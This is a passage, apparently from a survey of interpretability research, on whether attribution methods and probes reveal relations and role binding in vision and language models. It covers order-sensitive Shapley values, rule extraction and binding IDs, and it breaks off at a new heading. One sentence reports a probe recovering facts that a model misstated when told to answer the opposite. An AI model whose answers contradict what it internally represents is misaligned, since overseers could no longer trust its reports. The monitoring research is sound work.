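The two models have the same matrix for the correct caption, so someone who sees "dog" matched to the dog and "tree" matched to the tree cannot tell whether the model used their roles. *Flow-CLIP* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about properties. A caption that assigns the image's colours to the wrong objects still gets strong matches between words and patches, because every colour and object it names is in the image.

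The swapped caption separates the models. Their similarities already differ, but the matrix adds something here, because it shows which matches failed.

Moeller and colleagues also tested wrong captions, which they made by replacing one object in each caption with another plausible object. The similarity fell for 95.2% of the COCO captions and 89.1% of those from a second dataset. The score between the replaced word and the object's region fell in 95.2% and 74.1% of cases. These captions changed an object but not the roles, so a model that uses plain sums would also pass this test.

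Other experiments suggest that role-swapped captions would change CLIP's matrix only a little. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) trained a probe on CLIP's caption vectors to distinguish 1,280 short captions, such as "cat on mat", from versions with the two things swapped. The probe was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Garg and Shani consider this an upper limit, because the original order is usually more plausible and the probe may have used that difference. But the score could also understate how much the vectors record about order, because a vector can record an order without marking it as the original.

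The relation word also has little effect on the caption vector. Replacing it with another, such as "on" with "beneath", left the old and new vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means the same direction. Changing a colour gave 0.943. Yet the relation word could be identified almost perfectly from the hidden state at its token, so most of this information is lost when CLIP reduces the caption to one vector. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) similarly reports that heatmaps were no more accurate when the caption included a location word such as "left".

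Information can also be present in the vectors without affecting the comparison. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) draws this distinction for captions such as "an orange square and a blue triangle". Wei and colleagues note that a learned linear transformation of the caption vector can let the comparison use information about which colour belongs to which shape. Pair scores divide the similarity itself among pairs of inputs, so they are better evidence of what the comparison uses than a probe is.

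A score linking a verb to an object could reflect a relation or just correlations in the training data. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, applied Moeller and colleagues' method to 18 scenes from a well-known eye-tracking study. In one scene, the scores for "the boy will eat" favoured the cake before the caption had mentioned it, much as people's eyes move to the cake when they hear those words. This could mean that CLIP had assigned the cake to the role of the thing eaten. Shankar and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the scores come from correlations in the training data, where eating and cake presumably often occur together. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because no caption described the cake as eating something.

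### The cost of larger sets

Checking that a caption assigns the right roles involves at least two words and two image regions, but each entry in the matrix covers only one word and one region. Scoring all four together would be closer to the relation, but the number of sets grows quickly with their size. A CLIP model with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs of inputs, about 1.9 million triples and about 106 million sets of four.

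Recent methods reduce the computation needed. FIxLIP masks images and captions separately and then combines them, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions give a million measurements from 2,000 encoder runs. This made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole computation about five times faster, but FIxLIP only calculates pair scores. Tsang and colleagues' earlier method tests all pairs and merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. Two methods from 2025 that Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli cite use Fourier expansions to find interactions in the inputs of large language models. One assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions matter.

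Another shortcut in FIxLIP keeps only the tokens with the highest single scores. Keeping the top 72 leaves 2,556 pairs. This shortcut can discard the inputs that pair scores are meant to reveal, such as the two in the XOR example.

### Sequences instead of sets

A set of three or four parts is still unordered, so calculating larger sets does not add roles. A sequence can preserve order. An ordinary LRP heatmap adds up all the routes by which relevance reaches a part. One can also keep the routes separate. If $s_{ij}$ is the share of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to unit $i$ in the layer below, the relevance of one route through two layers is

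$$R_{i\to j\to k} = s_{ij}\,s_{jk}\,R_k$$

and adding up all routes that start at $i$ gives $i$'s usual score.

GNN-LRP scores routes through graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule or the objects in a scene. In each layer, every node receives information from its neighbours, so a route is a walk from node to node. The walk from the dog to the tree can have a different score from the walk from the tree to the dog. There can also be many walks to score. If ten nodes are all connected to each other and to themselves, three layers allow 10,000 walks.

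The direction of a walk is the direction in which information moved through the network, which need not match the direction of the relation. A network could determine whether the dog is behind the tree by sending information about the dog to the tree's node or the other way round. R and C could both send the content of the top slot to the bottom one and multiply there, and then every walk on the image (A, B) would have the same score in both models. A walk does follow a relation if the graph has an edge labelled "behind" from the dog to the tree, but then the relation is part of the input, and the reader can see it in the graph without any scores.

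## Can order and relations be given scores of their own?

Rearranging the input and measuring what changes is a more direct way to study order than following walks through a network. Lu and Datta used this idea to build order-sensitive Shapley values, an attribution method for text.

Ordinary Shapley values treat each word as a player that is either present or absent. Lu and Datta add a second player for each word, which stands for its position, so a sentence of $n$ words gets $n$ word scores and $n$ position scores. The value of a set of players is the model's output with missing words replaced by baseline values, averaged over shuffles of the words whose position players are missing. The usual Shapley formula then gives the scores, which are still complete.

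### Two words and two positions

We can treat the image with A above B as a sentence of two words. The four players are A, B, the top position and the bottom position. Fixing one position also fixes the other, because only one place is left for the other word. The words therefore move only when neither position is fixed, and the output is then the average over (A, B) and (B, A).

| Players present | R: A on top and B below | C: both present |
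|---|---|---|
| Both words and at least one position | 1 | 1 |
| Both words and no position | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 |
| Fewer than two words | 0 | 0 |

The four players can arrive in 24 orders. For R, the top position makes a difference only if both words arrive before it and the bottom position arrives after it. This happens in two of the 24 orders, and the output then rises from 1/2 to 1:

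$$\phi_{\text{top position}} = \frac{2}{24}\cdot\frac12 = \frac{1}{24}$$

The bottom position has the same score. All four scores must add up to 1, and the two words are interchangeable in the table, so each word gets

$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{2}{24}\right) = \frac{11}{24}$$

For C, the positions never make a difference. They score 0, and each word scores 1/2.

The scores now separate R from C, which ordinary Shapley values with an empty baseline could not do. The only new ingredient is the model's output for the swapped image. For models like R and C, which output 0 when a word is missing, each position score equals

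$$\frac{f(A,B) - f(B,A)}{24}$$

so it is the result of a swap test divided by 24.

The scores don't name the roles, however. A detector for "B above A" has the same scores on the swapped image, 11/24 for each word and 1/24 for each position. A high position score is not a sign of a relation either, as the other two models from the earlier comparison show:

| Model | A | B | Top position | Bottom position |
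|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: A on top and B below | 11/24 | 11/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| C: both present | 12/24 | 12/24 | 0 | 0 |
| T: A on top | 20/24 | 0 | 2/24 | 2/24 |
| H: half a point for each | 10/24 | 10/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

H checks the slots separately, but its position scores are twice as high as R's because a position affects H when even one word is present, and affects R only when both are. T does not depend on the bottom slot, but the bottom position still receives half the credit because fixing it keeps A on top.

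### Three rules that ordinary maps confuse

The three networks with identical maps came from Lu and Datta's test of this method. Each network read sequences of eight symbols. One learned to answer "yes" if the sequence began with a duplicate (as in 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7), another if two identical symbols appeared next to each other anywhere, and the third if the sequence contained any duplicate. Every network was at least 98% accurate. Lu and Datta then averaged the scores over 1,000 sequences that began with a duplicate, for which "yes" is correct under all three rules.

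Ordinary Shapley values gave equal credit to the first two symbols and none to the rest for every rule. The position scores highlighted the first two positions for the networks that detected an initial duplicate or identical neighbours, but not for the network that detected any duplicate.

To separate the two remaining networks, Lu and Datta shuffled differently, letting the fixed words shift along the sequence as long as they kept their relative order. The scores hardly changed for the network that detected identical neighbours, but they spread evenly over all eight positions for the one that detected an initial duplicate. This happened because moving almost any symbol could push the duplicate away from the start.

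They also measured how well the scores correlated with the correct answer, a list of 16 numbers marking which symbols and which positions matter. The results below are for transformers.

| Method | Correlation with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Order-sensitive, exact positions | 0.96 |
| Order-sensitive, relative order | 0.89 |
| Ordinary Shapley values, with 0 for every position | 0.76 |
| Gradients | 0.40 |
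| Integrated Gradients, shuffled positions as baseline | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.05 |

For recurrent networks, the three Shapley methods scored 0.97, 0.90 and 0.76. The 0.76 is about what one would expect from a method that ignores order. A map with perfect word scores and zeros for all positions has a correlation of about 0.65 when two positions matter and 1 when none do, which averages 0.77 over the three rules.

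Integrated Gradients had to use the transformer's positional encoding, and Lu and Datta suspect that its gradual path from the baseline passes through encodings that don't correspond to any valid sequence. Their own method avoids this but needs about 2,300 model runs per sequence, compared with about 330 for ordinary Shapley values.

### What position scores revealed about BERT

Lu and Datta's findings on BERT, an early transformer language model, are dated, but they show how position scores can be useful. One version of BERT judged whether one sentence implies another. It did badly on HANS, a test set where the two sentences share their words but often differ in meaning, for example because "the doctors" and "the lawyers" have swapped places. Lu and Datta compared it with two retrained versions. In the table, positive scores favour "implies" and negative scores oppose it. The scores are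 sums, averaged over types of sentence pair where the correct answer is "does not imply".

| Version of BERT | Word scores | Position scores | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on identical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Retrained with swapped sentences | 0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Retrained on cases that a model without word order could not learn | 0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

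Lu and Datta conclude that the original BERT relied only on which words occurred, and not on their order. Their numbers support a weaker claim, since a total of −0.60 means that word order pushed the model towards the right answer but not strongly enough.

The comparison between the retrained versions is more convincing. The position scores showed that the version trained with swapped sentences relied on order no more than before, even though both versions had the same ordinary Shapley maps for pairs with swapped nouns, which suggested that both had overcome the problem. The version trained with swapped sentences had only become less likely to predict that one sentence implies the other when they share words. Lu and Datta therefore predicted that it would do worse on pairs of identical sentences, where the first obviously implies the second, and its accuracy on them fell to 64%.

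Lu and Datta found a similar weakness in models that classify film reviews. For "not good", the position scores in BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT were close to zero, suggesting that the position of "not" hardly affected the result. When they added phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of positive sentences, without a comma, both models' accuracy fell to 85%. RoBERTa and StructBERT, two variants of BERT with improved training, stayed at 100%.

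More recent language models are sensitive to order in at least some tasks. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested whether they could restore scrambled expressions. Among expressions that a model could explain well in their normal form, the model recovered 40.2% when the scrambling left two neighbouring pairs intact, but 18.4% when it left none. Restoring order is a different task from judging implication, so this result doesn't show that these models handle roles correctly.

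### A score for every position

A position score measures how much it matters that a word stays where it is, but not where the word would contribute most to the model's output. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) computes a score for every part at every position. It averages the part's ordinary Shapley value over all arrangements that put the part in that position, which gives a table with one row per part and one column per position.

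In their example, someone draws items from a pile, and a hat is worth 3 points only if it comes after a bag. Gloves count only in pairs. The sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove is worth nothing because no hat follows the bag and there is no left glove to make a pair. All the ordinary Shapley values are therefore 0. But in the table, a hat's score rises from 0 in first place to 1.5 in last place, while the bag's score falls from 4.5 to 0. These scores show that the hats and the bag matter but are in the wrong order.

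For our models, with rows for A and B and columns for top and bottom, the tables are

$$R: \begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C: \begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

A detector for "B above A" has its two halves on the other diagonal. A reader can therefore now tell from the numbers alone which object has to be on top, as in the ideal explanation that split the cup's and the plate's contributions by role.

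This works because the roles of "above" match positions in the image. In the sentence "the nurse was treated by the doctor", the doctor comes last but is still the agent, and the table has no column for agents. The table also can't distinguish R from H, because with only two slots it consists of the ordinary maps for the two arrangements, which are the same for both models.

### From swaps to rules

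Instead of turning the effects of a swap into numbers, one can use them to find a rule, as the program by Rabold and colleagues did for the green and blue squares. The program, LIME-Aleph, combines two older tools. LIME hides random selections of patches, records the classifier's output for each altered image and fits a linear model that gives every patch one weight. Aleph searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The combination works as follows:

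1. LIME picks the few patches with the highest weights.
2. The program records each patch's colour and lists the relations between the patches, choosing from "left of", "right of", "top of", "bottom of", "on" and "under". The last two are for patches that touch.
3. For each relation on the list, it swaps the two patches in the image. It then updates the list, because moving a patch can also change its relations to other patches.
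4. It runs the classifier on the altered image. If the output reaches a threshold, the image becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one.
5. Aleph takes everything that is true of one positive example and drops conditions in search of a more general rule, which should cover as many positive examples as possible and avoid the negative ones.

The small network had learned to detect a green square to the left of a blue one in pictures 32 pixels wide with a red background. It classified 93.47% of the validation pictures correctly and gave the picture to be explained a score of 89.83%. LIME selected three patches, enough to cover both squares and some background. With a threshold of 80%, the original picture and the swaps gave three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found a single rule that fit all seven, and it was the correct one. For another picture, it found a rule with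 a different structure but the same meaning.

The background patch helps distinguish R from T, which only needs A to be on top. Swapping only the two objects cannot do this because both models change their answer. Exchanging B with a piece of background moves B while A stays in place, which should affect R's answer but not T's.

A second experiment was less successful. The network had to recognise towers with a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. With three patches, Aleph found only that the cyan square had to be on top of something, a rule that misclassified two of its 11 examples. With four patches, the rule required a cyan square above a blue one. Both rules hold for every tower but also for many pictures that are not towers, and Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they are too general.

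LIME-Aleph also depends on ordinary scores for its first step. If a patch matters but has a low weight, the program never swaps it.

### Rules about learned concepts

Real photographs are not made of coloured squares on a grid, so a program needs another way to find the things a rule can mention. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) take them from the network itself in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*. Their method, CoReX, examines the filters, or learned pattern detectors, in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. It treats each filter as a concept, such as a spout or a handle, which people can name afterwards.

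CoReX uses a version of LRP to find how much each filter contributed to the answer and where in the image. It outlines the regions of the most relevant filters and records relations between them from a fixed list that includes direction, distance and overlap. Aleph then looks for rules that separate the images the network put in one class from those it put in the other. One rule for telling teapots from vases is that a teapot's spout is to the right of its handle, which only covers teapots that face right.

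Unlike LIME-Aleph, CoReX doesn't swap anything, so a relation can enter a rule without affecting the network's answer. One rule for photographs that a network classified as women was that the eyes are above a smiling mouth. Nearly every upright smiling face meets this condition, so the network may have responded to the smile alone and not to the position of the eyes.

The rules agreed with the networks on 98.6% to 100% of the images, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The rules for the training and test images used different numbers of concepts, which suggests that Aleph learned separate rules for each set and that Finzel and colleagues measured agreement on the same images it had learned from. Aleph can also store an example that no rule covers as an exception, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

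Finzel and colleagues also switched off filters and measured the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. They first switched off the less relevant filters, and then also those that appeared in the rules.

| Images | Without the less relevant filters | Also without the filters in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and jumbled faces, training set | 0.992 | 0.299 |
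| Normal and jumbled faces, test set | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, test set (rules for women) | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training set | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cancerous and healthy tissue, test set | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The faces come closest to a role-swapped pair, because both classes contain eyes, a nose and a mouth and differ only in how these are arranged. The large drop shows that the network needed those filters, but it doesn't show that the network needed the relations in the rules, because switching off the mouth filter removes the mouth itself, not just its position below the nose. A better control would have been to switch off the same number of relevant filters that were not in the rules. For teapots and tissue, switching off the rule filters made no difference, so the network apparently did not need them.

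Four bird experts also ranked different explanations of how a network distinguished similar species. They preferred heatmaps combined with verbal rules to either one alone. Their rankings agreed moderately for sparrows (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but very little for blackbirds (0.18). The rankings are some evidence of which explanations experts find useful, but a useful explanation can still describe the network incorrectly.

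### Formulas that ignore order

Logic alone does not bring order into an explanation. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, give scores to formulas built from "and" and "not", such as "the word *good* is present and the word *not* is absent". They first divide the output among all sets of input parts. If the empty input has an output of 0, the terms for two parts are

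$$\mu_A = f(A), \qquad \mu_B = f(B), \qquad \mu_{AB} = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B)$$

The last of these is the pair score. A formula's score is the sum of the terms for all sets that make it true. "A and B" therefore gets $\mu_{AB}$, and "A and not B" gets $\mu_A$.

For R and C, $\mu_{AB}$ is 1 and the other terms are 0, so every formula has the same score for both models. H differs, because "A and not B" scores 1/2 for H and 0 for R. Formulas built from "and" and "not" can express any combination of what is present and absent, but they can't express "above" or "before". Schnake and colleagues can also calculate the terms from GNN-LRP walks, but they then add up all the walks that visit the same parts, which discards the order within each walk.

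The formulas are still useful for questions about which words are present. Schnake and colleagues searched for the formula that best matched how BERT judged the sentiment of sentences with "but" in the middle. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best formula required "delightfully" to be present and "strange it is" to be absent. Across 36 such sentences, the best formula required words from the second clause in 83.9% of cases and excluded words from the first in 93.5%.

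This suggested that the model mostly ignored what came before "but". Schnake and colleagues tested this by giving the model only the second clause of 410 sentences. Accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%.

The result shows that the second clause is enough, but not why. The model might follow the meaning of "but", or just give more weight to whatever comes last. The formula cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not represent order, and the researchers recognised the pattern only by looking at the sentences. Swapping the clauses, or replacing "but" with "although", would test this better.

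### What a swap can prove

Both LIME-Aleph and CoReX take their relations from a list that someone wrote beforehand. If the classifier for green and blue squares had relied on the distance between them, LIME-Aleph could not have reported it, since distance is not on its list. It might instead have found a rule about left and right that happened to fit. A longer list reduces this risk but creates another, because more rules will then fit the same handful of examples.

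Swapped images may also be unnatural. Rabold and colleagues could exchange squares cleanly because their pictures had a grid, but they note that objects in real photographs have irregular outlines. A cup pasted over a plate leaves visible edges that a classifier may respond to.

Scrambled sentences have the same problem. Lu and Datta accept it because they want to know how the model responds outside normal text, but it can make the scores uninformative. If a model gave the same neutral output for every rearranged sentence, all its position scores would be equal, and a reader could not tell which words had to be in order.

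Some swaps avoid this difficulty. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors whole photographs, which exchanges left and right without cutting anything out, and reports similar accuracy on the original and mirrored versions. Mirroring does not help with "above", because exchanging above and below would turn the photograph upside down. Instead, one can photograph the same objects in both arrangements, as with the two pictures of shelves.

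A rule can predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them. In CoReX, for example, one rule for photographs of women relied on an artefact at the image border. When Finzel and colleagues barred the rules from using that artefact, Aleph found others that matched the network just as well, except on one unusual photograph. The network had not changed, so at least one of these sets of rules did not describe what the network computed.

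This objection applies to the rule, not to the swaps. If a model describes both photographs of the shelves as "a cup above a plate", it is wrong about one of them, regardless of the rule or baseline. Each swap directly tests the model's behaviour and can expose failures that don't show up in ordinary accuracy.

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested ten vision-language models by swapping either the objects in the scene or the objects' roles in the question. They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly. They also gave written descriptions of the scenes to the language models inside these systems. Two of those language models were 50% accurate on simple artificial scenes, but they almost always answered "left" or "above" and got none of the pairs right.

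With images, five of the ten vision-language models were perfect on the artificial scenes, including all the pairs. On real photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.85% of the questions correctly. It got both versions right in 81.03% of pairs when the question changed and 78.31% when the objects changed places. A model with the same overall accuracy whose errors on the two versions were unrelated would get about 79% of the pairs right, so this drop does not point to a special weakness with swaps. But it does mean that the model's errors were not limited to a fixed set of difficult scenes, as they would be if it always got both versions right or both wrong.

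A model can pass both tests without comparing the two objects. If there are only two objects and one is always in the left half, the model can find the object that the question asks about and check which half it is in. It would then answer correctly after either swap. Song and colleagues also used scenes with three objects, where this shortcut fails for the object in the middle because the answer depends on which neighbour the question mentions.

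Better swaps can rule out more shortcuts, but they only distinguish models that answer differently on some input. R gives the same answer on every image as a program that answers "yes" whenever H's score exceeds 3/4, although R checks the two slots together and the program adds up separate evidence from each. One has to examine or change a network's activations to find out which of the two it resembles.

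## Do language models represent which entity is bound to which role?

Changing activations can distinguish two models that agree on every input. Suppose an image has A on top and nothing below, and we double the activation that carries the top slot's contribution in each model. In the program that answers "yes" when H's score exceeds 3/4, the score rises from 1/2 to 1, so the answer changes to "yes". R multiplies the two slots, so its output stays at 0 because the bottom slot is empty.

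In real networks, researchers usually copy an activation instead of doubling it. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on two inputs, replace an activation in the first run with the corresponding one from the second, and see how the answer changes. Much of this work on binding concerns language models. The results matter for judging heatmaps, because leaving out which entity fills which role is a failure only if the model stores that information.

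### Tags that link a name to a country

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses short texts, such as one where Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model must name the city where Bob lives. It can't recall the answer from training because each text pairs people and countries in a new way.

They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, the binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both words:

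$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad Z_{\text{France}} = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0)$$

$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1), \qquad Z_{\text{Thailand}} = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)$$

Here $f$ is the content of the word and $b$ is the tag, which has one version for entities ($E$) and another for their attributes ($A$). To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

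Addition lost the order of the duck and the capybara, but it works here because Alice and Bob have separate vectors.

Tags cannot be observed directly, so Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two of them. They subtracted the first country's activation from the second's and averaged over 500 samples to cancel out the particular countries. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap their tags and leave the words unchanged. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that fits the original text.

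| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

An accuracy near zero means that the model consistently chose the other country. If it had only lost the link, it would have guessed between the two and been right about half the time. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, since the words never changed.

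The tags are also fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in a text about three people and inserted tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the text's own kind of tag and 33% for guessing. With tags from a task with longer biographies, it was only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found that all sufficiently large models from the two families they studied used binding IDs, but they also found a question-answering task for which a model used a different mechanism.

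These experiments show that models track which country belongs to which person, but the roles are never ambiguous, because a person's name can't be a country. In "the doctor treated the nurse", either person could be the agent. A tag shared by the two words would only mark them as part of the same event. The tag has separate versions for entities and attributes, which might also distinguish roles, but these experiments can't establish that because their entities and attributes are also different kinds of word.

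### Reading out whole statements

If the tags can be compared, a probe can use them to recover which attribute belongs to which person. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes such a probe for texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Linear probes first detect the names and attributes at each token. The system then links each attribute to the name whose activation is most similar to the attribute's in a small "binding subspace". For a text about Alice in Laos and Bob in Peru, the output includes LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

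To find the subspace, they first moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess. They then considered small changes $x$ to a name's activation and $y$ to a country's activation, with $F(x,y)$ as the average probability of the correct answers. The mixed second derivative

$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

shows which pairs of directions restore the link. Integrated Hessians also uses mixed second derivatives, but for parts of the input instead of directions inside the model. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. When Feng and colleagues exchanged only these dimensions between two names, the model exchanged their countries.

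The probes were trained on template sentences and tested on new ones, on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories. Each text contained six statements. Overlap is the number of correct statements the probe found, divided by the number of distinct statements in the probe's list and the correct list combined.

| Text | All six statements correct | Overlap | Overlap with a random subspace |
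|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 0.78 | 0.29 |

The last column shows what remains without binding. Suppose a probe finds every word but gets only half of the links right. It produces three correct statements and three wrong ones, so its list and the correct list share three of nine different statements, an overlap of 3/9. With the random subspace, the probes for single words still worked, but they could not recover who lived where.

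This method also used a heatmap technique. Feng and colleagues found the layers and tokens that held information about each word using scores similar to GradCAM's. Linking the words still required comparing two activations.

The probe also showed that the binding stayed intact inside the model when its answers misstated the facts. When the text began with "Always answer the opposite", the probe recovered all six facts for 98% of the template texts, while questioning the model recovered them for only 7%.

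The method can only choose from fixed lists of 14 to 60 words, and its similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person mentioned from the third in a text about three people. It also infers the relation from the kind of attribute, so a country always means "lives in". Feng and colleagues list binding roles to fillers as future work.

### Looking back for the answer

Matching tags still leaves open how the answer reaches the end of the text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this in stories where, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes her container holds. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they found these steps:

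1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. These marks are called ordering IDs.
2. It copies the marks of the character and the container to the token of their drink, where they serve as an address.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it copies their marks to the final token, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's own mark, "second".
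4. Another lookup uses this mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. They tested the last step with a second story that reversed the order of the characters and had new drinks, so that the correct answer was the first drink, tea. They copied the activation of the final token from this story into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the activation already held the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the activation must have held the drink's position, which the model then used to look up the word.

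The answer "beer" is persuasive evidence because it is the wrong answer in the original story and doesn't occur in the other story. A general disturbance of the model would be unlikely to produce it so consistently. Each experiment used 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly beforehand.

Ordering IDs are compatible with another of Feng and Steinhardt's results, that the model's answers hardly change when two names trade positions. That test changed the positions that attention uses, while an ordering ID is part of the activation and moves with it.

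Some of the stories also described a relation between two characters, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Either character could be the observer, so these stories come closer to a role-swapped pair. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another mark at this sentence and later uses it to retrieve information about the observed character. When they copied the sentence's activations from a story in which the character could see the action, the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. This shows that the information controls the answer, but the researchers say that two characters are too few to determine exactly what the model retrieves.

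### Three ways to retrieve the same word

With only two or three pairs, marking each one by its order seems to be enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that models combine three methods of retrieval. In their example, a text lists what four people love: ale for Ann, jam for Joe, pie for Pete and tea for Tim. It then asks what Tim loves. A model could find "tea" in any of these ways:

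- The positional mechanism retrieves the drink or food in the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism retrieves whatever belongs to the name "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

All three give the same answer, so the answer alone can't reveal which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the final token's activation from this run into the first one, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism now predicts a different word:

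| What the copied activation carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The position "second pair" | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" when "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the "Tim" token can't store anything about "tea". The model therefore can't find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea", and must use a pointer to the name itself.

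In this design, a pointer to "pie" has the same effect as the finished answer "pie". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the original text. A finished answer would have made the model say "cod", but the copied activation did not. Copying the activation one layer later did produce "cod", so the earlier activation had carried a pointer that had no matching word in the original text.

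With 20 pairs or larger groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google. This figure understates the influence of position, which was still present but imprecise, because many answers that none of the mechanisms predicted came from groups close to the predicted position. The lexical mechanism helped most when the answer was the last word in its group, and the reflexive mechanism helped most when it was the first.

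Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined these findings in a formula for the score of the answer word in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The three mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional term is a bell curve that widens towards the middle of the list, and each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single group. The researchers fitted the weights to one part of their intervention results and tested the formula on another.

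| Causal model | Similarity to the language model |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All except the positional one | 0.67 |
| The same probability for every group | 0.50 |
| An exact position only | 0.44 |

The 95% agreement is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities, not the share of answers the formula predicted. A model that treats every group alike scores 0.50 on this measure. The scores in the table are for gemma-2-2b-it on one task, though the researchers report similar trends for another model and further tasks.

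The pattern itself has broader support, from nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten tasks. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten. The mixture also changed with text length. When 10,000 tokens of filler separated the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and information about position almost disappeared for most groups in the first half.

### How a small network learns to bind

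Nobody tracked how the language models above acquired these mechanisms during training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tracked how a transformer with 37.8 million parameters learned to bind variables. It read programs with 16 assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and had to give the value of one letter. Finding that value could take up to four steps, and other assignments were distractors.

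Both roles in an assignment take the same kind of filler: q = b gives q the value of b, and b = q gives b the value of q. An assignment is therefore closer to the example of the cup and the plate than a person and a country are. The network might still have an easier way to tell the roles apart, because the letter on the right must already have appeared in the program.

The network learned in three phases:

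| Phase | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| Early | About 12% | Answered with some number |
| Middle | 56% | Favoured numbers in the first two lines |
| Late | Over 99% | Followed the assignments |

Wu and colleagues then changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the altered program into the original run. They tracked where this changed the answer and found that the number moved from one assignment in the chain to the next in successive layers. They also found separate sets of directions in the residual stream for numbers and for letters. Replacing only the activations along those directions had the predicted effect in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for letters.

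The network had no built-in mechanism for binding, so this is a counterexample to the idea that one must be designed in. But it kept the shortcut from the middle phase. When the answer was in the first line, the network often sent that number straight to the end, and followed the assignments only when the shortcut would fail. So even a network with almost perfect accuracy may use the relation for one input and a shortcut for another.

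### When the facts change

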